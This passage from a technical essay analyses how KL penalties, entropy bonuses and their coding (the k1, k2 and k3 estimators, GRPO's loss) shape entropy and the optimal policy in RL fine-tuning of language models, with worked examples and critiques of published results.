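| Twelve tokens, rare ones at 0.001 | 0.428 | 0.233 | +0.195 | −0.067 |

In the last row, the ten rare tokens add 0.330 nats under the natural gradient, more than the 0.135 that the two common tokens subtract. Under the plain gradient, the rare tokens add only 0.0003, so the common tokens determine the sign of the total.

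The two kinds of step always agree when the vocabulary has only two tokens, when the reference is uniform, or when the policy is a sharpened or flattened copy of the reference. With three or more tokens and a nonuniform reference, they can disagree if the policy differs from the reference in some other way, for example by suppressing one group of tokens while flattening another.

Neither formula fully describes a network, because an update meant for one token also affects others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* gives a version for any architecture. It averages over pairs of tokens, weighting each pair by the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities, which measures how much an update that raises one token's probability also raises the other's. If the gradients of different tokens are orthogonal, the average simplifies to the squared-probability form. This condition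 can hold only approximately, because the gradients always average to zero over the policy's samples, and exactly orthogonal gradients could do so only if they were all zero.

A more general argument shows which part of the result survives in a real network. Write C for the cross-entropy to the reference. A plain gradient step on the penalty moves the parameters by ηβ(∇H − ∇C), so the entropy changes by

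ΔH ≈ ηβ (‖∇H‖² − ∇H · ∇C)

The squared length ‖∇H‖² can't be negative, so to first order the entropy bonus never lowers entropy in any architecture, provided that the step uses the exact gradient of the entropy being measured. The product ∇H · ∇C can have either sign and any size. Using a different kind of gradient changes how length and direction are measured in both terms. The entropy bonus's first-order effect on entropy stays non-negative, but the effect of the whole penalty can change sign.

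This matters for the closest published result. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, extend the policy-gradient theorem to an objective with a reference penalty. Their second theorem adds

ηβ Cov_π(log π, ∇KL)

to the reward's contribution, averaged over contexts. If ∇KL means the derivative of the KL with respect to each token's logit, this is the squared-probability formula above in a more compact form. Cao and colleagues say that the term makes a "positive contribution" to entropy and counteracts collapse, and they attach no condition to this claim. As a general statement it is wrong, since the term is −0.032 for the flatter policy.

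Their method does make it more plausible that the penalty raises entropy. It applies the penalty only at positions where the policy's entropy is below a threshold, with β = 0.5 at most of them and β = 2 where log-probability and advantage also vary together strongly. If training has sharpened the policy at those positions, the penalty will tend to flatten it again. But low entropy alone isn't sufficient. The first twelve-token policy has much lower entropy than its reference, and a plain gradient step on the penalty still lowers the policy's entropy. A larger β strengthens the effect without changing its direction.

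Cao and colleagues also conclude that their method keeps entropy above some positive minimum throughout training. The theorem does not establish this, because it describes only one small step, and the reward can outweigh the penalty at any step. Their entropy curves come from the complete method, which also orders the training problems from easy to hard, so the curves can't show whether the KL term by itself raises or lowers entropy.

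### Adding the reward

For a natural-gradient step on the full objective, the contributions of the reward and the penalty add up:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov_π(log π, A) + ηβ [Var_π(log π) − Cov_π(log π, log π_ref)]

The reward's covariance is usually positive in reasoning tasks, because a capable model already tends to give higher probability to better answers. Cui and colleagues found it larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence better predicts correctness, than on hard ones. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* gives the same explanation for falling entropy, and adds that even training on fresh samples at every step does not prevent the decline.

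*CE-GPPO* (2025) divides the reward's effects on entropy into four cases. Raising the probability of a likely token or lowering that of an unlikely one reduces entropy, while raising an unlikely token or lowering a likely one increases it. The same cases apply to the penalty, which gives a negative score to tokens the policy makes more likely than the reference does and a positive score to those it makes less likely. For the sharper policy, the penalty lowers the likely token "the" and raises the unlikely tokens "a" and "her", and all three changes increase entropy. For the flatter policy, it raises "the" and lowers "her", and both changes reduce entropy.

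If "the" earns a reward of 1 and the other two tokens earn nothing, then at the sharper policy the reward lowers entropy at a rate of 0.243 nats per unit of η, and the penalty raises it at a rate of 0.333β. With β = 0.1, the net rate is −0.210, so the penalty slows the fall by about a seventh. The two effects balance at β = 0.73, where the sharper policy is already close to the optimum and an update hardly changes it.

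When the reference is a frozen copy of the initial policy, the penalty has no first-order effect on entropy at the first step, whatever the value of β, because the variance and the covariance cancel. The reward for "the" lowers entropy at a rate of 0.312 on that step, with or without the penalty. The penalty can oppose the fall only after the policy has moved, and its effect grows as the policy becomes sharper. Raising β therefore does not prevent an initial drop in entropy, but it can stop the drop sooner.

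Rewarding "a" instead would raise entropy at a rate of 0.162 at the first step. If training flattened the policy this way, the penalty would start to lower entropy. At the flatter policy, a reward for "the" lowers entropy at a rate of 0.066 on its own, and the penalty speeds up this fall by 0.101β.

In a full response, an early token also determines which positions come later, and the policy may differ from the reference there. The expected penalty at those positions counts toward the early token's advantage. In the earlier example, the sharper policy differs from the reference by 2 nats at the token after "her", so choosing "her" adds an expected future penalty of 2β. Training then lowers the probability of "her", which is already rare, and this reduces entropy at the first position by 0.141β. The penalty's total effect on the first token's entropy is therefore +0.191β, rather than the +0.333β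 obtained by counting only the penalty on the current token.

KL-Cov, a method that Cui and colleagues built on their theorem, also differs from a penalty toward a fixed reference. It selects the tokens with the highest covariance, 2 in 1,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and penalises divergence on those tokens from the policy that generated the current samples. Each round of sampling replaces that policy, so the penalty limits the size of each change but does not pull the model back to its starting point. A higher coefficient gave higher entropy in their runs, but this does not show that a stronger penalty toward a fixed reference would do the same.

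### How closely the formula fits training

Tests of the covariance formula have had mixed results. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and removed the mechanism that limits the size of an update. They treated the whole response as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss were both large early in training and then settled at lower levels, and the covariance stayed positive. The evidence for the formula is that the two curves look similar, although the abstract describes an exact match. The test covers only the reward's contribution, because their default setup had no reference penalty.

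*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a much weaker link between the covariance terms and the changes in entropy. Both fluctuated from step to step, and their rank correlations were generally small. The paper suggests that the optimiser may be the cause. The theorems assume plain gradient descent when they convert advantages into logit changes, while trainers usually use adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter.

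In contrast, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs, leaving out runs that had failed. A covariance approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. The predictions explained about 94% of the variation in the observed changes, with a median relative error of 12.7%. A line fitted to predicted and observed changes had a slope of 0.993, so the predicted sizes were also close to correct.

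These findings are compatible if the unreliable step is the conversion from advantages to logit changes. The covariance formula follows from the softmax and holds for any small enough change in the logits. Predicting that change from the reward requires assumptions about the network and the optimiser, and the penalty formulas above rely on the same assumptions. Their sign rule is therefore more reliable for explaining which tokens push entropy up or down than for predicting the next entropy value in a training run.

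The formulas omit some influences on entropy. PPO and related methods ignore the gradient from a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. *CE-GPPO* found that most tokens outside this limit have low probability. Ignoring their gradients removes updates that would have raised entropy if the tokens were rewarded, or lowered it if they were penalised. Numerical precision can have a similar effect. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the measured probability ratio too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early, which restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and favours a decline in entropy.

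Batch averages can also hide which tokens the entropy change comes from. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance of 0.003 across all tokens, but 5.654 among the top 0.02%. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the extreme tail, nominally 1% of tokens, accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance when the text so far belonged to a failed attempt, and 5% to 18% when it belonged to a successful one. For one training method, however, ties made the tail much larger than 1%.

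The penalty's contribution could be just as uneven, with a few positions determining the sign of the average. Trainers can check this by recording the variance of log π and its covariance with log π_ref at each position, alongside the total KL. Computing the variance and covariance requires only the two models' next-token probabilities.

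## Theory of the optimum: what separate weights on the two terms do

The covariance formula gives the direction of a single update. The result of many updates depends on the objective, and the policy that maximises it has a closed form even when the entropy and cross-entropy terms have different weights.

### Solving the objective

With entropy weight α and cross-entropy weight β, the objective for one prompt is

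E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − α log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

The probabilities must sum to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − α log π(y) − α + β log π_ref(y) − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting everything that does not depend on y into a constant Z yields

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α) / Z

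For any positive α this is the only maximum, because entropy is strictly concave and the other two terms are linear in the probabilities.

The table applies the formula to the "She opened" example, where the reference probabilities of "the", "a" and "her" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward is 1 for "a" and 0 for the others.

| α | β | "the" | "a" | "her" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.521 | 0.405 | 0.074 | 0.899 |
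| 2 | 1 | 0.443 | 0.390 | 0.167 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.372 | 0.013 | 0.721 |
| toward 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.975 |

Equal weights give the Bayesian posterior from earlier. As α approaches zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest value of r + β log π_ref. With β = 1 that response is "the", which scores −0.357. Only "a" earns a reward, but it scores 1 − 1.609 = −0.609. Once β falls below about 0.80, "a" scores highest. With β = 0 the reference has no influence, so "the" and "her" are equally likely because neither earns a reward.

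The entropy weight α acts as a temperature. Raising α while β stays fixed divides the same scores, r + β log π_ref, by a larger number, so it raises the optimum's entropy unless all the scores are equal. Raising the cross-entropy weight β can raise or lower the entropy. With α = 1, raising β from 0 to 0.2 increases the entropy from 0.975 to 0.985 nats, but raising it further to 1 reduces the entropy to 0.899 nats.

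If every response earns the same reward, the optimum is proportional to the reference raised to the power β/α. For a reference of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, setting α to twice β gives 0.523, 0.280 and 0.198, which is flatter than the reference. Setting α to half of β gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, which is sharper. A policy that starts as an exact copy of the reference will therefore move away from it under unequal weights, even though the rewards are equal.

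Many trainers never set two weights explicitly but add an entropy bonus to a KL penalty, which has the same effect. A penalty with coefficient β and a bonus with coefficient c give

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + c H(π) = E[r] + (β + c) H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

so α = β + c. A bonus of 0.001 added to a penalty of 0.001 doubles α and reduces the exponent on the reference to 0.5. Added to a penalty of 0.1, the same bonus leaves the exponent at 0.99. An entropy bonus can only raise α above β, and going below β would take a negative bonus.

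Changing the ratio of the weights also changes the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, which a single coefficient cannot do. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that under an ordinary penalty, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they have under the reference, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a correct answer that the reference rarely gives more likely relative to one that it often gives. With α = 2β, the reference's seven-to-one ratio of "the" to "her" shrinks to 2.6 to one. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good responses that are unlikely under the reference.

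### The same formula in different notations

Researchers have arrived at this objective several times, with different aims and conflicting symbols. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) adds an entropy bonus to a KL penalty to keep agents exploring while they learn several tasks at once. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) introduces H-DPO, which lowers the entropy weight, mostly to make language models' output distributions sharper. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) introduces Soft Preference Learning, which raises the entropy weight to make language models' outputs more varied. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tunes both weights to adapt existing control policies to new requirements.

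| Source | Entropy weight, α here | Cross-entropy weight, β here | Exponent on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teh and colleagues | c_KL + c_Ent | c_KL | their α |
| Omura and colleagues | their α × their β | their β | 1 / their α |
| Slocum and colleagues | α | β | β/α |
| Wang and colleagues | α̂ | ω′ | ω′/α̂ |

The symbol α is the easiest to misread because Distral and H-DPO define it differently. In Distral, α is the exponent c_KL/(c_KL + c_Ent), so a smaller value means a flatter policy. H-DPO uses α for the ratio of the entropy weight to the cross-entropy weight, so a smaller value means a sharper policy. Distral's β is the reciprocal of the entropy weight.

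Wang and colleagues also offer a reason to set the weights separately. Suppose the reference is itself the optimal policy for some earlier reward r₀ with an entropy weight α₀. Then log π_ref equals r₀/α₀ minus a constant, and the two-weight objective becomes

E[r + (β/α₀) r₀] + α H(π) + constant

On this reading, β determines how much the old reward counts and α how random the new policy is. The ordinary penalty sets both with one coefficient. This is the right choice if the two rewards should count equally and the new policy should have the old one's entropy weight, α₀, but a trainer often does not know α₀ or want to keep it. The reading needs some care for a pre-trained language model, because any distribution is optimal for some r₀, and that r₀ may reward habits of web text that nobody wants to preserve.

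The same formula solves the constrained problem in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which is to maximise entropy subject to a minimum expected reward and a maximum KL from the reference. If the multipliers on those constraints are λ₁ and λ₂, then α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, so α exceeds β by 1/λ₁. The paper proves that the resulting entropy is at least that of the ordinary penalised optimum with the same β, which also follows from the temperature argument above.

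However, only the ordinary optimum satisfies both of their constraints. They set both thresholds at the values it attains, and they show separately that it minimises the KL among policies with at least that much reward. Any policy with more entropy must therefore give up some reward or move further from the reference, so the theorem does not establish that diversity can increase without a trade-off.

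### A loss for preference pairs

DPO has no entropy term to reweight, but separate weights can still enter through the link between rewards and optimal policies. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

r(y) = α log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + α log Z

The constant Z cancels when one subtracts the reward of a rejected response y_l from that of a preferred response y_w to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the preference model that DPO uses, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the loss

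−log σ( α log [π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − β log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] )

The entropy weight multiplies the policy's log-ratio between the two responses, and the cross-entropy weight multiplies the reference model's. Omura et al. and Slocum et al. both derive this loss, although the proof in Slocum et al. has sign errors in its intermediate lines. In code, the change only requires replacing one coefficient.

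Unlike ordinary DPO, the new loss can differ between pairs at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. The expression inside σ is then (α − β) log [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)], which is zero for every pair only if the weights are equal. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the loss starts at 1.313 if the preferred response is 10 nats less likely than the rejected one under the reference, and at 0.313 if it is 10 nats more likely. The gradient is 2.7 times as large in the first case. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, so an entropy weight above β initially puts more emphasis on pairs in which people preferred the longer response, and one below β puts less.

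The loss also cannot train the policy in the limit as α goes to zero, because the policy drops out of it. The objective still has an optimum in that limit.

### The majority argument

Slocum and colleagues use the formula to explain why preference training narrows a model's output. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer response y to response y′. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly gives the two responses a reward difference of log [p/(1 − p)]. The optimal policy then has the odds

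π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]^(β/α) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/α)

If the reference is indifferent between two responses and α = β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters, which is odds of 4 to 1, gives the policy odds of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, to 1. It then produces the majority's choice about 99.9999% of the time. With the same weights, a 60/40 split leads the policy to produce the majority's choice 98.3% of the time. For a 51/49 split, the figure is 60% when both weights are 0.1 and 98% when both are 0.01. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1.

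The optimum is this extreme because the penalty for reaching it is small. Always giving y instead of splitting evenly raises the expected reward by 0.693. The policy's KL divergence from a reference that splits evenly is then 0.693 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.069.

With α = 1, the raters' odds enter unchanged, so the policy reproduces the 80/20 split apart from the influence of the reference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) also arrived at α = 1 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They looked for an added term that would make the optimal policy match the raters' preferences exactly. The term must satisfy a differential equation whose solution is −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. They conclude that the KL penalty biases the policy even when the reward model represents human preferences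 perfectly.

The amplification comes from the small entropy weight α, although both papers attribute it to the KL penalty. An entropy weight of 0.1 with no reference term would also turn an 80/20 split into 99.9999%. An ordinary KL penalty with α = β = 1 causes no amplification, and its optimum is the raters' distribution multiplied by the reference's. Separate weights help because they allow α = 1 with β below 1, which reduces the reference's influence.

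The 99.9999% figure also assumes that the reference gives both responses equal probability. At α = β = 0.1, the formula raises the raters' odds to the tenth power but leaves the reference's odds unchanged. To bring the policy back to an even split, the reference would have to give the minority's response a log-probability 13.9 nats higher, ten times the raters' log-odds of 1.39. Such a gap would be extraordinary between two one-word answers to a survey question, but between two 40-token responses it requires an average difference of only 0.35 nats per token. The argument is therefore much stronger for opinions on multiple-choice questions than for the choice between two particular paragraphs.

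The stated effect of β = 0.1 also assumes that one unit of reward is one nat of log-odds, because the reward affects the optimum only through r/α. Bradley–Terry training puts rewards on that scale, but if a trainer then halves them, β = 0.1 gives the result for β = 0.2, and the policy's odds fall from about a million to 1,024.

An 80/20 split is harder to interpret. It could come from two groups with different values, or from one group that judges correctly four times in five. Both would give the reward model the same training data. In the second case, amplifying the majority removes errors, as a vote does. Slocum and colleagues concede this, noting that raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference data they use and that much of this may be noise. They recommend an entropy weight between β and 1. Xiao and colleagues call for matching preferences only on prompts with no single correct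 answer.

Matching proportions over responses also differs from matching them over opinions. Suppose the majority's view has one natural phrasing and the minority's has four, and raters prefer the majority phrasing to each of the others by 80 to 20. With α = 1 and a reference model that gives all five phrasings equal probability, the majority phrasing gets probability 4/8 and each minority phrasing gets 1/8. Each opinion therefore gets a total probability of 1/2, even though the policy matches every pairwise preference.

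The same counting problem is far worse when β is zero. With the 50,272-token vocabulary of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, there are about e²¹⁶ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even if e⁶⁰ of them make sense, nonsense strings outnumber sensible ones by a factor of about e¹⁵⁶. With α = 1, the reward model would have to score nonsense 156 points lower to keep it to half of the output. Xiao and colleagues assume that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum. When they trained OPT-1.3B with β at zero, its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

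Their remedy adds a penalty of −log ε, for a small number ε, to every response they class as meaningless. This brings back a crude reference, since it is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a distribution that is uniform over sensible responses and gives each meaningless response ε times as much probability as a sensible one.

### Whole responses and token temperature

An entropy weight above β flattens the distribution over whole responses, and one might expect to get the same result by sampling at a higher temperature. The resemblance is close on paper. If π₁ is the optimum under the ordinary penalty, the optimum with a different α and the same β is

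π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^(β/α)

Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature for this reason. Ordinary sampling software instead applies a temperature to each next-token distribution and rescales the result to sum to one. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same distribution over responses only if the product of those rescaling factors is the same for every response. The product generally varies because the next token is more uncertain in some contexts than in others.

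In the earlier example, "the" leads to ten equally likely endings and "a" to a single certain one. Here, "her" also leads to just one. The table shows the probability of each opening when the power β/α is 2, which sharpens the distribution, and when it is 0.5, which flattens it.

| Scaling | "the" | "a" | "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Sharper, whole response | 0.495 | 0.404 | 0.101 |
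| Sharper, each token | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| Flatter, whole response | 0.776 | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| Flatter, each token | 0.523 | 0.280 | 0.198 |

Squaring the probabilities of whole responses makes "the" less likely, while the token temperature makes it more likely. Squaring shrinks the ten responses that start with "the", at 0.07 each, by a much larger factor than the single response that starts with "a", at 0.2. A token temperature ignores how the probability of "the" is split among its endings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that scaling whole responses favours tokens with a few likely continuations over tokens with many unlikely ones.

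Whole-response scaling also preserves the ranking of responses, but token temperature can change it. The response beginning with "a" is the most likely before scaling. After token-level sharpening, its probability is 0.074, below the 0.091 of each response beginning with "the".

Sharpening whole responses always lowers entropy, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-token example in which lowering the token temperature can raise it. The first token is "1" with probability 0.51. The second is "1" with probability 0.51 if the first was "1", and 0.01 otherwise. Total entropy is 1.074 nats at a temperature of 1, falls to 1.058 at one third, rises to 1.077 at one tenth, and then keeps falling as the temperature drops further. The rise occurs because a lower temperature makes the policy more likely to choose "1" first, which leaves the second token more uncertain.

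Nobody can compute the normalising constant for whole responses directly, so the standard approach is to apply temperature to each token. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) fine-tuned models to approximate temperature scaling over whole responses. Training with separate weights aims at the same kind of distribution.

Training may not get close to this optimum. Slocum and colleagues trained models at global temperatures of up to 11 and report that the output never became mostly nonsense, although under the formula it should have. For example, at the last token of a response, where both kinds of scaling coincide, the ordinary optimum might give one sensible token a probability of 0.9997 and 30,000 unsuitable tokens one in 100 million each. At a temperature of 11, the unsuitable tokens would together receive more than 99.9%. Models that stay coherent at this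 temperature have probably not reached the optimum. This weakens the majority argument, because its figure of 99.9999% also describes an optimum.

### One Gaussian and two peaks

Omura and colleagues argue for an entropy weight below β. They start with a small problem that has no reward, fitting a single Gaussian (a bell curve) to a mixture of two Gaussians by minimizing the reverse KL. The two components have equal weight and standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. When their means were 4 apart, the best fit spanned both peaks and put much of its probability in the valley between them, even though reverse KL is often said to settle on one peak. A language model that did the same would often produce text that is unlikely under its reference model.

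A Gaussian that matches one well-separated peak has twice the mixture's density there, so its KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats. A wide Gaussian has a higher cross-entropy because it covers the valley between the peaks, but each doubling of its standard deviation also adds 0.693 nats of entropy. If the valley is shallow enough, the wide Gaussian has the lower KL. Reducing the entropy weight to 0.6 times the cross-entropy weight cuts the benefit of each doubling by 0.277 nats, and at that setting the best Gaussian moved to one peak. With the means 5 apart, a ratio of 0.8 was enough to move it. With the means 6 apart, the best Gaussian fit a single peak, the wider one, without any reweighting, and lower entropy weights moved it to the narrower, taller peak.

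This example applies only partly to language models. A single Gaussian cannot represent a mixture of two, so it must either cover the valley between the peaks or miss one of them. A language model that starts as a copy of its reference already matches every peak, with a KL of zero. Without a reward, there is no such tradeoff, and lowering α just sharpens the reference. The Gaussian example becomes relevant when the reward moves the target to a distribution that the network cannot represent well. How often this happens is an empirical question.

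Omura and colleagues acknowledge the extra sharpening and defend it by noting that users often sample at temperatures below 1, which produces a distribution the model wasn't trained to produce. A lower entropy weight builds the sharpening into the objective. This argument is better than the Gaussian one, but it supports setting α below β only for tasks where people would have lowered the temperature.

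### When the reference follows the policy

The formula for π* assumes a fixed reference, but in Distral the reference is also trained. Each task has its own policy, and a penalty keeps these policies close to a shared policy, which serves as the reference. Training continually fits the shared policy to the average of the task policies, so that a skill learned on one task can help with another.

Teh and colleagues consider the case of a single task. The shared policy can then copy the task policy exactly, which makes the KL zero and reduces the objective to expected reward. The cross-entropy to a perfect copy equals the policy's own entropy, so it cancels the entropy bonus inside the KL. With no penalty left, the policy can become greedy, always taking the action with the highest expected return.

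If the reference moves in rounds, each round maximises the penalised objective and then copies the resulting policy into the reference. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(k r/β), where π_ref is the original reference, so k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k. In the example with a reward for "a" and β = 1, that token's probability is 0.405 after one round, 0.649 after two, 0.974 after five and 0.9998 after ten. The KL within each round can stay small.

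A separate entropy bonus changes the destination. With α above β, each round gives a policy proportional to π^(β/α) exp(r/α), where π is the policy from the round before. Repeating this leads to

π(y) ∝ exp( r(y) / (α − β) )

The policy stays random, and its effective entropy weight is the weight of the bonus alone, c_Ent in Distral's notation. Teh and colleagues consider this randomness essential when there are several tasks. Without it, if one task is easy, all the policies may converge on its solution before the harder tasks have produced any reward.

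This limit does not depend on the original reference. Each round multiplies the exponent on the reference by β/α, so with α = 2β the exponent falls to less than a thousandth of its original value after ten rounds. This loss is harmless for an agent with a few possible actions. For a language model, the limit is the case β = 0, in which nonsensical texts outnumber sensible ones and only the reward model makes them less likely. Some recipes for language models do update the reference during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) proposes one. With an ordinary penalty, such updates let the policy sharpen further. An added entropy bonus limits the sharpening but does not preserve the reference's information about which text makes sense.

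## How the penalty is coded, and when the code keeps the entropy bonus

The results so far assume that an update follows the exact gradient of the penalty, which training code rarely computes. The code usually evaluates both models at the tokens the policy sampled, estimates the KL from them, and differentiates that estimate automatically. Two implementations can log the same KL on average but update the policy in different directions, and only some implementations contain an entropy bonus.

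### Three estimates of one divergence

Summing over the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so trainers usually keep only the log-ratio of the sampled token, ℓ = log π(a) − log π_ref(a). In a blog post, John Schulman described three estimates built from it, now known as k1, k2 and k3:

k1 = ℓ
k2 = ℓ² / 2
k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

k1 is the quantity that the reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, so its average equals the KL, but it can be negative for a single token. k2 is never negative, but its average generally differs from the KL. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero over the policy's samples as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can, so k3's average also equals the KL. k3 is also never negative. The table gives the values for the sharper policy in the "She opened" example.

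| Token | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.251 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| "a" | 0.08 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| "her" | 0.02 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.121 |

k3 has a reputation for low variance, which it deserves only when the two models are close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew samples from a narrow Gaussian and estimated its KL from a wide one, where the true value is 1.134. Over four batches of 10,000 samples, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, and k3 between 0.66 and 0.98. A policy that training has sharpened is narrow in the same way.

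### Reward or loss

A trainer can put any of these estimates in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that the optimiser minimises. In the reward, the software treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts β times it from the score. In the loss, the software adds β times the estimate and differentiates through it.

The choice matters because the KL is an average over samples whose probabilities themselves depend on the policy. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

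∇E[k] = E[k ∇log π(a)] + E[∇k]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. One comes from changes in how often the policy draws each token, and code that puts the estimate in the reward computes only this part. The other comes from changes in the estimate for a given token, which is all that code computes when it puts the estimate in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace several errors in open-source code to the assumption that differentiating a good estimate of the KL gives a good estimate of its gradient.

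All the derivations use the fact that ∇log π(a) averages zero over the policy's own samples.

With k1 in the reward, the expected gradient is E[ℓ ∇log π]. This omits the term E[∇ℓ] = E[∇log π], but that term is zero, so the result is the exact gradient of the reverse KL. It includes both the entropy bonus and the cross-entropy term.

When k1 is used as a loss, its expected gradient is E[∇log π], because the reference's log-probability does not depend on the policy's parameters. This expectation is zero, so the penalty has no expected effect and adds noise to every update.

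Differentiating k2 gives ℓ ∇log π, the same expression that k1 produces when used in the reward. So although k2 is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, its gradient is correct on average. Tang and Munos derived this in June 2025, and Liu and colleagues later gave a longer proof of the equivalence.

For k3 as a loss, the derivative is (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π. The 1 averages out, which leaves

−Σ π(a) [π_ref(a)/π(a)] ∇log π(a) = −Σ π_ref(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

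This is the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call that divergence "reverse".) The forward KL splits too, but into different terms:

KL(π_ref‖π) = −H(π_ref) + H(π_ref, π)

A k3 loss contains no entropy bonus because its entropy term is that of the reference model, which is fixed, as the data distribution is in pre-training. Training can change only the other term, the policy's average negative log-probability on tokens sampled from the reference.

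This case is common. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, adds β times k3 to the loss. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and later used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *What Broke & Why*, published in November 2026, nearly every GRPO implementation still has this problem. Tang and Munos point out that the result is accidental. Multiplying the correction π_ref/π − 1 by a number λ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but makes the gradient λ times the forward-KL gradient, so the regularisation disappears when λ = 0.

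k3 in the reward is the remaining combination. The two parts of the gradient must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, so this placement gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Subtracting the penalty then pushes the policy to increase its forward KL, which has no upper limit as the policy abandons a token. For the sharper policy, the penalty is largest for "her", which is already too rare, and training makes it rarer still.

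| Estimate and place | Number multiplying ∇log π | Expected gradient | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ℓ | reverse KL | yes |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | zero | no |
| k2 as a loss | ℓ | reverse KL | yes |
| k3 as a loss | 1 − π_ref/π | forward KL | no |
| k3 in the reward | k3 | reverse KL minus forward KL | yes, but opposed by the forward-KL part |

To weight the two terms separately, a trainer can multiply −log π by α and log π_ref by β in the reward. In the loss, these weights would not change the expected gradient, because log π_ref of a sampled token has no gradient and −log π has an expected gradient of zero.

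Small changes to the code can also weaken the entropy bonus without removing it. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes how AlpacaFarm, an open-source framework for training on preferences, sets negative values of k1 to zero before subtracting them from the reward. With this change, the sharper policy is penalized only for "the", and a natural-gradient step raises entropy by 0.061 per unit of ηβ, compared with 0.333 for the unmodified estimate.

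The size of β does not carry over between implementations either. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, but it leaves its KL loss unscaled. If one response in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the division makes the reward nearly three times as large relative to the penalty. If the trainer instead includes the penalty in the reward before normalising, the division scales both equally. Subtracting the group's average without dividing also preserves their balance. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this scales the reward's gradient and the penalty's by the same factor.

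### What the forward KL does to entropy

The covariance formula also gives the effect of a k3 loss on entropy. Its gradient gives each token a score of β(π_ref/π − 1), which already averages zero. A natural-gradient step multiplies the token's probability by 1 plus η times that score, to first order, so

Δπ(a) ≈ ηβ [π_ref(a) − π(a)]

The policy moves in a straight line toward the reference. Putting this into ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ log π gives

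ΔH ≈ ηβ [H(π_ref, π) − H(π)]

Entropy rises if the reference's tokens surprise the policy more, on average, than its own tokens do. Since H(π_ref, π) equals H(π_ref) plus the forward KL, the same change is

ΔH ≈ ηβ [H(π_ref) − H(π) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

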